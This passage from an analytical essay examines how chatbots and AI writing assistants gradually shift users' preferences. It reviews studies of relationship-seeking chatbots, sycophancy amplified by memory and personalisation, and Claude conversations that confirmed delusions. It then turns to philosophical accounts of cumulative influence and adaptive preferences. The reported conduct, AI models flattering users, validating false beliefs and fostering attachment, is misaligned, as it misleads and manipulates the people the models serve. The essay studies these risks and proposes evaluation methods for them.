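People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who discussed whatever they liked, but slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Emotional dependence here means feeling distressed without the chatbot and feeling a need for it. The personal-topics group's stated preference had moved furthest towards AI, so wanting to discuss a problem with ChatGPT seems to be different from depending on it emotionally. However, the trial first measured dependence after a week of use, so it would have missed any jump in the first few days.

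Heavier users fared worse on every measure. They were lonelier at the end, socialised less, depended more on the chatbot and reported more compulsive use. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between topics, because participants chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes. The analysis adjusts for their initial loneliness, but not for later events, such as a break-up in the second week, that could make someone lonelier and also give them more to talk about.

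### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with different "doses" of friendliness. They made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 by adding or subtracting different amounts of a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, talked about its supposed feelings and tried to build a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version, and participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

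In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the cold ones. Attachment, however, grew. People's weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with the friendlier versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end of the month, those with relationship-seeking versions also scored 5.8 points higher (95% interval 3.2 to 8.5) on intention to seek AI companionship in future.

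People can come to want a chatbot more while liking it less, so a survey that measures only enjoyment could miss their growing desire for it. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing this pattern. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a cold one, one additional person showed it.

Attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship peaked with the moderately friendly version, at half the maximum setting, and the friendliest version put some people off. By the researchers' measure, a typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a setting of about 0.3 on the same scale, not far below the peak.

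The effects also developed at different speeds. People saw the relationship-seeking versions as much more like a friend and less like a tool, by about 14 points. This difference was already there at the first weekly survey and didn't clearly grow, while sadness at parting kept rising. The preference that Shi and colleagues measured could have appeared early and stayed level, or it could have kept growing.

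To see what repetition adds, Kirk and colleagues had another 1,506 people talk with the AI once and come back a month later. By then, the relationship-seeking versions had no clear effect on the intention to seek AI companionship (1.3 points). But the daily users answered at the end of their month of chats, while the others answered after a month without any, so the difference between the groups could reflect how recently they had talked with the AI rather than an effect that builds up over many sessions. The results would look much the same if a single conversation raised intentions by 5.8 points and three-quarters of that faded within the month.

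### A chatbot that agrees

The preferences discussed so far are about the chatbot itself. Conversations could also change what Nora wants from her job, her partner or her government, for example if the chatbot agrees with her. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when agreement isn't warranted.

Suppose Nora is 60% sure that her manager wants to get rid of her. She describes a curt email, and the chatbot agrees that it looks bad. If she assumes that the chatbot would agree 80% of the time when she's right and 40% of the time when she's wrong, its agreement doubles the odds that she's right, and she should be 75% sure. If she mistakenly counts each reply as a new opinion, she would be 98% sure after five such conversations, and she may want to leave a job she was happy in. But if the chatbot would have agreed whatever she said, its agreement isn't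 evidence, and she should still be 60% sure.

Careful reasoning may not prevent this. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which even an idealised user who updates her beliefs rationally after every reply can gradually come to believe something false.

The experiments on real people are less alarming. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people discussed decisions with a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The chatbot was sycophantic on average, as about 85% of 249 surveyed experts had expected, yet the conversations made people's choices less polarised. Perhaps even an agreeable reply mentions things the person hadn't considered. The result fits the earlier finding that an AI could weaken people's political views but not strengthen them. Neither study tested months of agreement about a personal matter like Nora's,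 where the chatbot has only her account of what happened.

People seem to like being agreed with. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective version of an AI 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering version 4.47. The ordinary version scored about as well as the flattering ones, possibly because ordinary assistants are already quite agreeable. Flattery didn't prolong the conversations, which lasted 3.3 exchanges with the most flattering version and 3.6 with the objective one. So flattery may make a chatbot more pleasant without increasing people's exposure to it, at least within one discussion.

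Agreement from chatbots could also change how people feel about each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that actively affirms users' views with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and reaches the conclusion in its title. If that's right, Nora's preference could move towards chatbots because talking to her friends starts to feel like more effort, even if she likes the chatbot no more than before.

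### A chatbot that remembers

The other difference between a long series of conversations and many separate ones is memory. A chatbot that stores what Nora has told it can adapt to her, and may then reflect her opinions back to her.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US students brought their everyday questions to a chatbot, averaging about 90 questions each. The researchers then gave these histories to five AI models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

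With no conversation history, the share of sycophantic answers ranged from 30% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding a short profile of the user, which a model had distilled from the conversations, raised the share by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding the full conversations instead raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the information about the user.

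Some of the effect occurs even without information about the user. When the researchers supplied unrelated, computer-generated conversations, Gemini's share still rose by 9 points and Llama 4 Scout's by 15. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, didn't become significantly more sycophantic with either the conversations or the profiles, so memory doesn't inevitably cause the problem.

Political mirroring was more selective, increasing only when the model had correctly inferred participants' views from the conversations. In those cases, participants' ratings of how closely its explanations of policy issues matched their own views rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A chatbot that Nora uses only for recipes and spreadsheets may therefore never mirror her politics, but if she complains to it about the government, it could start to do so without her asking.

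Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that measured how LLMs' answers changed after two weeks. In the article, Jain warns heavy users, "You may find yourself in an echo chamber that you can't escape," but the study did not measure whether the participating students' opinions changed.

Kirk and colleagues tested how a chatbot's memory affects people and found that it made little difference. They randomly gave some participants a version that could draw on earlier chats. Participants noticed the difference, rating that version's memory at 84 out of 100 and the other's at 33. But memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the AI or on their psychological health, and it made the AI seem only 3 points more like a friend. The experiment didn't test the more worrying possibility, that memory hardens people's opinions.

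A chatbot's memory might also keep a preference from changing. Yao argues that a chatbot's earlier guesses about a user remain in the conversation and influence its later guesses, so its replies depend less and less on what the user has just said. Suppose Nora complains about her job throughout March. By June she has a new manager and, without the chatbot, would have stopped minding. If the chatbot still assumes she wants to leave and keeps asking about her job search, she may go on wanting to leave. As with a recommender that keeps suggesting what someone liked last year, that would be an induced shift even though her answer to a survey stayed the same. Yao's paper is conceptual and presents no data, so this remains a hypothesis.

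### What 1.5 million conversations can reveal

Experiments on chatbots involve volunteers and fairly mild topics. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, instead examined about 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. An AI model rated the risk in each conversation from none to severe, so that no researcher had to read private chats.

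Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude did something like confirm a delusion, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software.

Claude distorted users' beliefs more often through sycophantic validation, in which it endorsed what the user already suspected, than by inventing false information. Most of the patterns the researchers identified also escalated within a conversation, as users built on each confirmation. Each step in a drift may therefore be a single reply, and a user may take dozens of these steps in one evening.

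Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated instances compound, but they can't test this because their study doesn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. It also can't show how severe cases are distributed among people. If they occur at random, someone like Nora, who has 200 conversations a year, would have about a 14% chance of at least one in that time. If they instead happen repeatedly to a few people in crisis, those people are almost certain to have one, and Nora's chance is much lower. The second possibility is more likely, since the rates rose steeply with signs of vulnerability such as acute distress or isolation.

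The ratings also mostly describe risk, not change in the user. Signs that a user had acted on a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted actions in 0.018%. Some users, for example, sent a message that Claude had written and later felt that it wasn't really them. The researchers found no confirmed case of a user making value judgements that weren't their own, which is the category closest to preference drift. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may not return to tell the chatbot. The AI raters were also imprecise. Over 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean rating a "severe" case as "moderate".

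In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The mix of people giving feedback may have changed over that time, so the trend doesn't show that individual users were drifting. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. If a company trains its models on such ratings, it could reinforce the behaviour in the next version of the chatbot, creating a feedback loop.

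### Did people simply learn that it helps?

One favourable explanation for the shift towards AI is that people tried it and found it useful. In the five-minute experiments, those who talked with the AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. People who had asked for a human were more sceptical at first, but after the chat they thought as highly of the AI's support as those who favoured AI had at the start. The month-long trial also fits this explanation. Participants who discussed non-personal topics learned little about confiding in ChatGPT, and their preference hardly changed.

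Kirk and colleagues' results fit less well with the idea that people want more contact with chatbots because they discover that it helps them. A month with a relationship-seeking AI did not detectably improve people's emotional health, loneliness or social connection. The AI lifted their mood after each chat by about 2.5 points more than a cold AI did, but this benefit shrank over the month. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, while the friendlier versions left them more inclined to seek AI companionship. If people were discovering that the chats helped, they would normally feel more helped over time. Still, they may only want a few minutes of relief on a bad evening, which a questionnaire about general well-being could easily miss.

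People in the 28-day trial learned about only one of their options, like the diner who is offered Georgian food but never Ethiopian. The trial didn't give them daily conversations with a considerate stranger, though a single such conversation seems to have lowered people's preference for AI in the shorter experiments. If Nora confides only in ChatGPT for a month, her opinion of people could become outdated even if her opinion of chatbots is fair.

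## Why a test of single interactions can miss the total

Nora could easily have resisted or undone any one of the 8,450 small influences that year. So a company that checked them one at a time would approve them all, however much her preferences had changed by December.

### What it takes to resist an influence

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, gives a precise version of the idea behind the reversibility test. He argues that an influence preserves someone's freedom of choice if it leaves her with at least the options she had before and she can easily resist it, meaning that she could effortlessly decline what it pushes her towards if she didn't want it.

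To resist an influence easily, a person must be able to notice the pressure and stop herself from going along with it, and neither the influence nor her circumstances may make either much harder. Time pressure, stress, tiredness and distraction can all make resisting harder. For policies aimed at many people, Saghai judges ease of resistance by what an average member of the group could do.

This test is stricter than checking that nobody has removed an option. Saghai's example is a television advert for a medicine, in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers are free not to buy the medicine, but the pictures distract them from the information that might put them off. The advert fails the test, and so would a writing suggestion containing a false statistic.

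This test mostly works for a single influence. It catches tricks even when they leave all of a person's options open, and it relies on what she wants, so a company doesn't have to decide which films or taxes she should like.

Saghai's article covers control over particular choices, and he doesn't claim that passing the test makes an influence acceptable. In his reply to critics, *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013), he says the degree of control matters morally but doesn't settle whether an influence is right or wrong. He also thinks many everyday choices need no special protection, while people should keep substantial control over the broad shape of their lives. But thousands of everyday choices may together affect that shape.

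### Two systems that pass the same rule

Suppose a company allows any influence that shifts a preference by less than 0.05 SD and that the user can undo with one click. Its writing assistant shifts Nora's support for a carbon tax by 0.04 SD a week, which is one point on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25. Each week's shift meets both conditions, so the company allows it.

If 60% of each shift fades every month, about 81% is left after a week, and the total levels off at 0.04 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.21 SD, or about 5 points. If 40% of each shift is permanent, the permanent part alone adds up to 52 × 0.04 × 0.4 ≈ 0.83 SD in a year, or about 21 points. That would move someone from the middle of the population to a more favourable view than about 80% of people hold. The rule gives the same result in both cases because it depends only on the size of one step.

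The same rule would forbid a single open conversation like the one in Kalla's experiment, which moved attitudes by 0.36 SD. If 40% of that shift were permanent, 0.14 SD would remain. The rule would therefore forbid this conversation but allow a series of influences that leaves a shift nearly six times as large.

A lower threshold doesn't solve the problem. To keep the lasting shift below 0.05 SD a year, the company would have to limit each weekly influence to about 0.0024 SD. An experiment would need about 2.7 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

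It isn't clear that any real system moves people by 0.04 SD a week. Kalla's covert chatbot moved people by less than that in eight weeks. People who wrote with a slanted assistant moved much further in a single session, but nobody has measured how much of that shift lasts.

### Ways to miss the total

The simplest failure is that nobody adds up the steps. A reviewer who approves 52 influences of 0.04 SD each has approved a total of 2.08 SD without seeing that number. The sum alone isn't enough, because it is the same whether the effects fade or last. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. It warns against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use just because none of its sampled outputs was unacceptable. The warning also applies to tests of longer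 conversations if reviewers label only the final answer.

A test can also miss the total if it compares each step with the previous state instead of the original one. Saghai compares a person's options with her situation just before the influence, which is sensible for one influence. But by week 40, Nora's situation already includes whatever effects remain from the first 39 weeks. A reviewer who compares her with herself a week earlier will find a shift of at most 0.04 SD every time.

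Nora's preferences also change along the way. Saghai distinguishes influences that go against what someone wants, help her do what she already wants, or create a preference where she had none. He says that easy resistance doesn't apply to the third kind, because she has no wish to refuse. In his reply to critics, he softens this and says that such influences may or may not be easy to resist. Suppose Nora has no opinion on carbon taxes in January, and the first few suggestions give her a mildly favourable one. Later suggestions in favour of the tax help her say what she already thinks, so they no longer look like pressure.

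People can also fail to notice steps that they could easily undo. On Saghai's account, people with strong and settled preferences are likely to notice when their behaviour conflicts with their aims. That conflict is obvious after a large push but hard to notice after a tiny one. Most people who wrote with slanted assistants didn't notice the slant, and participants in the Swedish experiments corrected only about half of their altered answers.

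Suppose Nora has a 2% chance of noticing and undoing each week's influence. Over a year, she has a 65% chance of catching at least one, but on average she undoes only about one of the 52, which leaves her with a lasting shift of about 0.82 SD. Resisting any single video, completion or conversation is effortless, but checking all 8,450 of them for ten seconds each would take her more than 23 hours a year.

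Finally, undoing the last step doesn't undo the earlier ones. If Nora deletes the assistant's latest suggestion, the lasting effects of the other 51 remain. Earlier steps can also change what a person sees later. On X, for example, the algorithm led people to follow accounts that then stayed in their feeds.

Saghai borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg between options that lead nowhere further, such as an extra brand of toothpaste, and options that open up new ones, such as a choice of university. If a recommended video changes what Nora sees next month, it is a little like the second kind, even though it seems to be the first.

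### The man with the pain dial

Philosophers have studied series of steps that each look harmless. The man with the pain dial, described earlier, comes from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990). White (2017) sets out the conditions in full, including that every week he may try out and compare different settings before deciding whether to turn the dial up. Nobody tricks him, and he can find out exactly what setting 1,000 feels like, but he can still reach it one step at a time.

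The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that the preferences of Quinn's self-torturer form a loop. He prefers each setting to the one before it, from 0 up to 1,000, because each step pays him for a difference he can't feel, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. He therefore can't rank the settings from best to worst, and comparing neighbouring settings never gives him a reason to stop. Quinn thought he should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it, which means judging the series as a whole.

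Some philosophers doubt that neighbouring settings are really indistinguishable. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by Tenenbaum and Raffman, discusses a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy in which the self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96%. He would never feel that difference in a single comparison, but it would appear in the record. Tenenbaum and Raffman aren't convinced that this solves the puzzle, partly because he may care only about how he feels at the moment. The proposal still suggests that a drift too gradual for Nora to feel could show up in enough data.

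Like the self-torturer, Nora compares each step with the one before, and each seems fine. But she can stop at any time, and because many influences fade, she may then recover some or all of her earlier tastes, whereas his dial never turns back. She is worse off in another way, because he can compare his current setting with 0 every week, but she can't return to her January tastes for an afternoon to see whether she preferred them.

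The self-torturer also dislikes pain from beginning to end, so his regret is good evidence that something has gone wrong. But Nora's preferences change, so she may be content in December. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets aside people who have changed so much that they no longer have any lasting concerns, and focuses on those whose choices serve their continuing concerns badly. If Nora still values making up her own mind, she may belong to the second group. If the influence has changed that too, it's less clear whose judgement should count.

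### Harms too small to notice

Parfit (1984) asks whether an act can be wrong because of effects that nobody could notice. In a case he calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any one turn makes, but ends up in severe pain. If unnoticeable effects could never make an act wrong, no turn of the switch would be wrong and the torturers would never have acted wrongly, a conclusion Parfit calls absurd.

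That case most closely resembles one company influencing one user, because one agent takes all the steps and one person bears the total effect. In another version, the Harmless Torturers, each torturer presses a button that turns each of the thousand victims' switches once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any of them noticeably worse off. Nora's situation is more like this version if different companies make her feed, writing assistant and chatbot, and each contributes a little to the same shift. Parfit held that each torturer acts wrongly as a member of a group that together causes great suffering.

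Parfit (1988) later changed his explanation, arguing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, that nobody needs to appeal to what a group does, because each act has a small but real effect and these effects add up. The choice between the two explanations hardly matters when one company delivers all 52 influences, but it matters more when several companies contribute, because on the later view each has to answer for the effects of its own acts.

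The draft also notes that each further act may have as much effect as the last, less effect, or none once enough people have acted. If persuasion saturates, Nora's hundredth slanted suggestion could be nearly harmless even though the first fifty were not.

Tiny chances can matter in the same way. Parfit points out that engineers shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a reactor component will cause a catastrophe, because there are many components, reactors and days. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a smoker who always wants one more cigarette. One hypothesis they consider is that each cigarette has only a low probability of causing a dangerous mutation.

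Influences on preferences could work like this too. If each of Nora's 4,600 completions had one chance in 1,000 of permanently changing her mind about something, there would be a 99% chance of at least one such change within a year. But a reviewer who examined 100 completions would have a 90% chance of picking none that changed her mind.

Parfit's cases differ from AI influence because severe pain is plainly bad for the victims, while a new liking for cooking may be good for Nora. Li and colleagues similarly note that repetition can help people learn and pursue their own goals, so anyone who claims harm has to specify an adverse outcome. Parfit's argument means that a company can't defend its influences just by pointing out that each one is small, but it doesn't show whether their total is bad.

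The torturers also know what they are doing, while a company may not know that its assistant leans one way. In his draft, Parfit judges acts, for practical purposes, by what a person has reason to believe rather than what they actually believe. So a company that has good reason to suspect a lean has a poor excuse if it hasn't measured it.

### Friends, schools and cultures

Friends, schools and cultures also change people in small steps, and have probably changed Nora far more than any software has. If her flatmate plays jazz every evening, she may come to love it without noticing when that happened, though she could have asked for silence on any evening. Few people would say the flatmate had done anything wrong, and if such changes failed a test, much of friendship and education would also fail it.

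Gradual change isn't bad in itself, as the objection says, but people already judge each other's influence over whole sequences of interactions. Suppose Nora's partner makes a mild complaint whenever she arranges to see a friend. She can easily ignore each complaint, but after two years she hardly sees anyone else. Saying that Nora was always free to disagree would be a poor defence of her partner. The partner's behaviour differs from the flatmate's in its purpose and in its effect on her life over time, and one complaint wouldn't reveal either.

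Schools are different because children have no settled views on much of what they learn, so it makes little sense to ask whether they could easily resist a lesson. In democracies, people accept schooling partly because the curriculum is public, voters can change it, and children also hear from their families and friends. These safeguards apply to years of influence rather than to single lessons.

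AI systems also differ from friends in degree. The flatmate influences a handful of people, and Nora influences the flatmate in return. A company can give millions of people the same slight push, and its software can adjust each push according to how the person responded to the last. Li and colleagues add that one assistant may advise someone on work, relationships and shopping, which used to involve separate services or people. They also say that hardly anyone but the user and the provider sees those conversations.

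Parfit argued that common-sense morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does a lot of harm in total must noticeably harm particular people. Like AI systems, advertisers, churches and governments can affect millions of people a little at a time, so a test of whole sequences should apply to them too.

### The freedom to quit

Unlike the man with the dial, Nora can stop using the assistant whenever she likes. If the assistant's effects fade steadily, being able to stop protects her well. Her shift of 0.21 SD would fall to 0.08 SD a month after she stopped and to about 0.01 SD after three months.

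If 40% of each influence lasts for good, quitting after a year leaves the 0.83 SD in place. Quitting after three months would leave only about 0.21 SD, but she would have to realise by then that something was happening. Quitting is also a bigger sacrifice than rejecting a suggestion, because she might have to give up the assistant's help with all her emails to escape its influence on one political question.

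The influence may also change whether she wants to quit. In the experiment with relationship-seeking chatbots, some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, so staying isn't good evidence that someone approves of the chatbot's effect on them. Being free to quit protects people from drift mainly when the effects fade or when they can see the total while it is still small.

### Rival influences

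Other things influence Nora besides her assistant. If a newspaper moves her 0.04 SD the other way each week, and its effects last equally long, she ends up where she would have been without either. Influences in random directions also mostly cancel, as in the earlier coin-toss example. They would typically leave a lasting shift of about 0.12 SD after a year (0.04 × 0.4 × √52), compared with 0.83 SD if they all pushed the same way. This objection is strongest in contested politics, where each side pays to answer the other.

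But rivals cancel an influence completely only if they reach the same person on the same subject with about the same strength. If the newspaper pushes Nora back by 0.03 SD a week instead of 0.04, the difference adds up to a lasting shift of 0.21 SD in a year. On many subjects, there may be no rival. Nobody campaigns against Georgian restaurants, and few organisations try to talk people out of confiding in chatbots. Competing assistants might also lean the same way if companies train them on similar data and for similar goals.

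The average may stay the same while individuals shift, as when assistants strengthen mild views on both sides. Researchers have to follow individuals over time to find out whether the influences cancel out.

### What a test of a whole sequence would ask

A better test would cover everything a system does to a person over a period such as a year. Someone running it would have to ask:

- Where would this person's preferences be now if she had never used the system?
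- How far from that baseline has the system moved her in total, allowing for fading, saturation and opposing influences?
- How much of the shift would remain three months after she stopped, and how much after a year?
- When her preferences shift, does the system's next response tend to correct the shift, maintain it or strengthen it?
- Could an ordinary user notice the total shift and reverse it without unusual effort?
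- Is the shift bad for her, by a standard that the shift itself didn't produce?

Asking whether people can notice and reverse the total change in their preferences applies Saghai's criterion to the whole series. To answer that, people would need to see how far their preferences had moved, which an undo button for the latest suggestion doesn't show them.

Li and colleagues suggest varying how often an interaction repeats, the order in which users disclose things, the pauses between sessions and whether the system has a memory. Simulated users can help show how a system behaves over a long history, but only studies of people can establish that people change. Because such studies are expensive and could delay useful products, Li and colleagues would match the evidence required to the product's role, with less testing for a tool that does a single task than for a personal adviser that someone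 consults for years.

Tests of single interactions would still be worth running. A false statistic in one suggestion is a fault regardless of how much a person's preferences shift over a year, and finding it is much cheaper than following people for that long.

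## Whose standards should judge a changed preference

In January, Nora would rather talk to a friend than to her chatbot about anything that matters to her. By December, after 200 conversations with the chatbot, she prefers it. (In the 28-day chatbot trial, people who discussed personal topics moved in this direction, though most of them still chose humans.) In January, she would have been dismayed to learn that this would happen. But in December she is content, and thinks she used to overrate how well her friends listen.

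Suppose January Nora gives a life in which she drifts like this 3 out of 10, and a life in which she doesn't 8. December Nora gives them 9 and 4. If January's scores have weight w and December's have the rest, the totals are:

drifting: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

not drifting: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

Each Nora prefers her own life by five points, so the result depends only on how much weight each Nora's preferences get. Drifting comes out better only if w is less than one half.

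Neither extreme is attractive. If only January's scores count, a change Nora didn't already want can never be good for her, but people grow to love things they once scorned, such as opera or living in the country. If only December's scores count, any influence is justified as long as it changes her enough that she approves of it.

### Wanting only what one can get

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about people who adjust their wants to their circumstances. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, asks why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of justice if the available options shaped those wants. His example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only satisfied wants count, keeping the grapes from him does no harm, because he no longer wants them. Elster calls such a preference adaptive, since the fox has it because he believes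 the grapes are out of reach, not because of what they are like.

Adjusting to limits isn't always a mistake. A pianist who knows she will never be good enough for the concert hall may deliberately put her ambition into teaching. Elster calls this character planning and has no objection to it. The fox's preference, by contrast, changes without his intending or noticing it.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, replies that an unconscious origin can't be what is wrong with a preference. Most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire to eat or sleep, and nobody thinks they threaten a person's autonomy. Elster also describes autonomous desires as those left after he removes the badly formed ones, which doesn't explain why some are badly formed. Colburn attributes the problem to covert influence, meaning an influence whose explanation the person is necessarily unaware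 of. It undermines her autonomy because she hasn't decided on the preference for herself.

It is hard to say whether slanted writing assistants are covert in this sense, because warning people about the slant didn't measurably weaken its effect. People may have known about the slant without realising that it was influencing them.

Elster's account also covers only some kinds of drift, because it concerns options that people can't have, and a chatbot mostly adds an option. It would be sour grapes if Nora's friends had all moved abroad and she had then decided that people were tiring anyway. But if her friends are still a bus ride away and she has come to prefer the chatbot, Elster's account doesn't apply, however the preference arose.

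### What a good life needs

Another approach is to judge a preference by the life it leads to, regardless of how it arose. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, from LibreTexts, explains that many philosophers cite adaptive preferences as a reason not to measure wellbeing by happiness. Nussbaum (2001) discussed the problem in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, part of a symposium on the economist Amartya Sen. Nussbaum and other capability theorists hold that people are entitled to certain opportunities whether or not they miss them. On this view, a woman who is content without schooling because no girl in her village ever had any has still lost something.

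The philosopher Serene Khader developed a different version for the case of poor and oppressed women in the global South. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she calls a preference adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
- It formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing.
- The person might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

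Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't think such preferences have to be irrational or unconscious. She also thinks people in these conditions stop wanting only some of what is good for them, whereas she reads Nussbaum as claiming that they generally stop wanting it.

She warns outsiders against three mistakes that anyone judging Nora could make. They might take Nora's choices for her preferences, when she talks to the chatbot at midnight only because her friends are asleep. They might overlook a trade-off, such as giving up evenings out to get enough sleep. Or they might mistake an unfamiliar way of living for a deprived one, since some people live well with little company.

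The obvious objection is that whoever decides what flourishing is could impose their own idea of it. Khader responds by starting from a vague, minimal idea and working out the rest with the person concerned. This makes the approach more respectful but less useful for judging drift. A minimal standard is enough to condemn a life of complete isolation, but it is little help in judging a shift from weekly to monthly dinners with friends, and almost none in judging a change in musical taste. Khader also admits that people who really don't want to flourish are a hard case for her.

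*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues that critics who appeal to adaptive preferences misunderstand what a preference is. People who have accepted a bad situation may still prefer a better one, even if they have stopped pursuing it. If so, many apparent adaptive preferences are ordinary choices from a poor set of options, and improving the options would show this.

### Approving of one's own preferences

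In 2009 the philosopher Donald Bruckner argued that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. He separates the good ones from the bad by how the person herself appraises them. Suppose Nora injures her knee, gives up running and comes to love swimming. If she thinks about the change and is glad of it, it would be strange to call her love of swimming defective just because an injury led to it.

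This approach needs an account of what counts as reflecting on a preference. If any reflection counts, people can endorse plainly confused preferences, but if they must first know everything relevant about the alternatives, nobody could meet the standard. Bruckner acknowledges this difficulty but does not resolve it.

Preference drift raises a further problem because the influence may have changed the standards a person uses to judge her preferences. Colburn describes a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, and just as strongly disapproves of herself for being disobedient. On reflection she endorses obedience, but her reluctance seems more independent. In the same way, a chatbot might change Nora's idea of what friendship is for along with her preference for friends. She would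 then approve of the result, but her approval would be weak evidence that the change was acceptable.

### Earlier and later selves

Several philosophers have studied choices that change the person who makes them. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argues that being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, which can be stronger or weaker. When the psychological connections are weak, we may regard the later self as a different self, who is less bound by the earlier self's commitments. A promise Nora made to herself in January should therefore count for a lot in December and perhaps for much less in thirty years.

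It's unclear which Nora's standards this view supports. If the two are only weakly connected, January Nora has less right to decide how December Nora should live. But a company that weakened the connection has done something closer to replacing her with another person than to helping her.

In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) suggests that the theory of rational decision works for middle-sized choices but not for very small or very large ones, much as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects. The large choices she has in mind transform the person who makes them. In *Opting*, a summary from the mid-1980s, she contrasts making such a decision with converting and with drifting, in which someone is carried along.

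L. A. Paul calls the large kind of decision a transformative choice, and her best-known example is becoming a parent. According to an Oxford University Press blog post (2021), she argues that people may have no satisfactory reasons for making such choices, at least on the usual assumptions about rational choice. A future parent can't simply consult her present values, because having a child may change them. She also can't fully know beforehand what parenthood will be like for her.

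Someone considering having a child knows that she faces a big decision, and she can take a year over it and talk to people who have children. Nora only decided, 200 times, whether to open an app. Each decision was an ordinary one that decision theory handles well, but nobody asked her whether she wanted to become a person who confides in software.

Parfit, Ullmann-Margalit and Paul therefore explain why the problem is hard more than they solve it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a solution.

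### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self chooses for the whole group, much as a government chooses for citizens who disagree, and should use a weighted average of all the selves' values.

The opening calculation was a simple version of this, but under Pettigrew's rule only the selves who exist in a possible life score that life. If Nora never drifts, there is no December Nora who prefers the chatbot, so nobody gives that life a 4. Her values stay as they were in January, and that life scores 8 whatever the weights are. Drifting still scores 9 − 6w, which is more than 8 only if w is below one sixth. In the opening calculation, w only had to be below one half.

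This seems more sensible than the simple version, in which a person who never exists can complain about a life she doesn't have. The rule has odd results for young people, though. If every year of life has equal weight and Nora lives to 84, the years before the drift are less than a sixth of the total only if it happens before she is 14. With these scores, the same drift is bad for her at 30 but good for her at 10.

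Pettigrew thinks a person ought to give some weight to each self whose values she doesn't find morally abhorrent, but the weights needn't be equal. He thinks she should give more to a self who made sacrifices for her or whom the decision will affect most, and may give less to a future self in whom she doesn't recognise herself.

*Nudging for changing selves* (2022) applies the method to government nudges. Thaler and Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it influences would judge themselves better off afterwards, after reflecting with full information and no errors of reasoning. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that this test fails when the nudge changes people's values. A government could nudge a contentedly childless man into adopting, knowing that he would come to love the child and be glad he had adopted.

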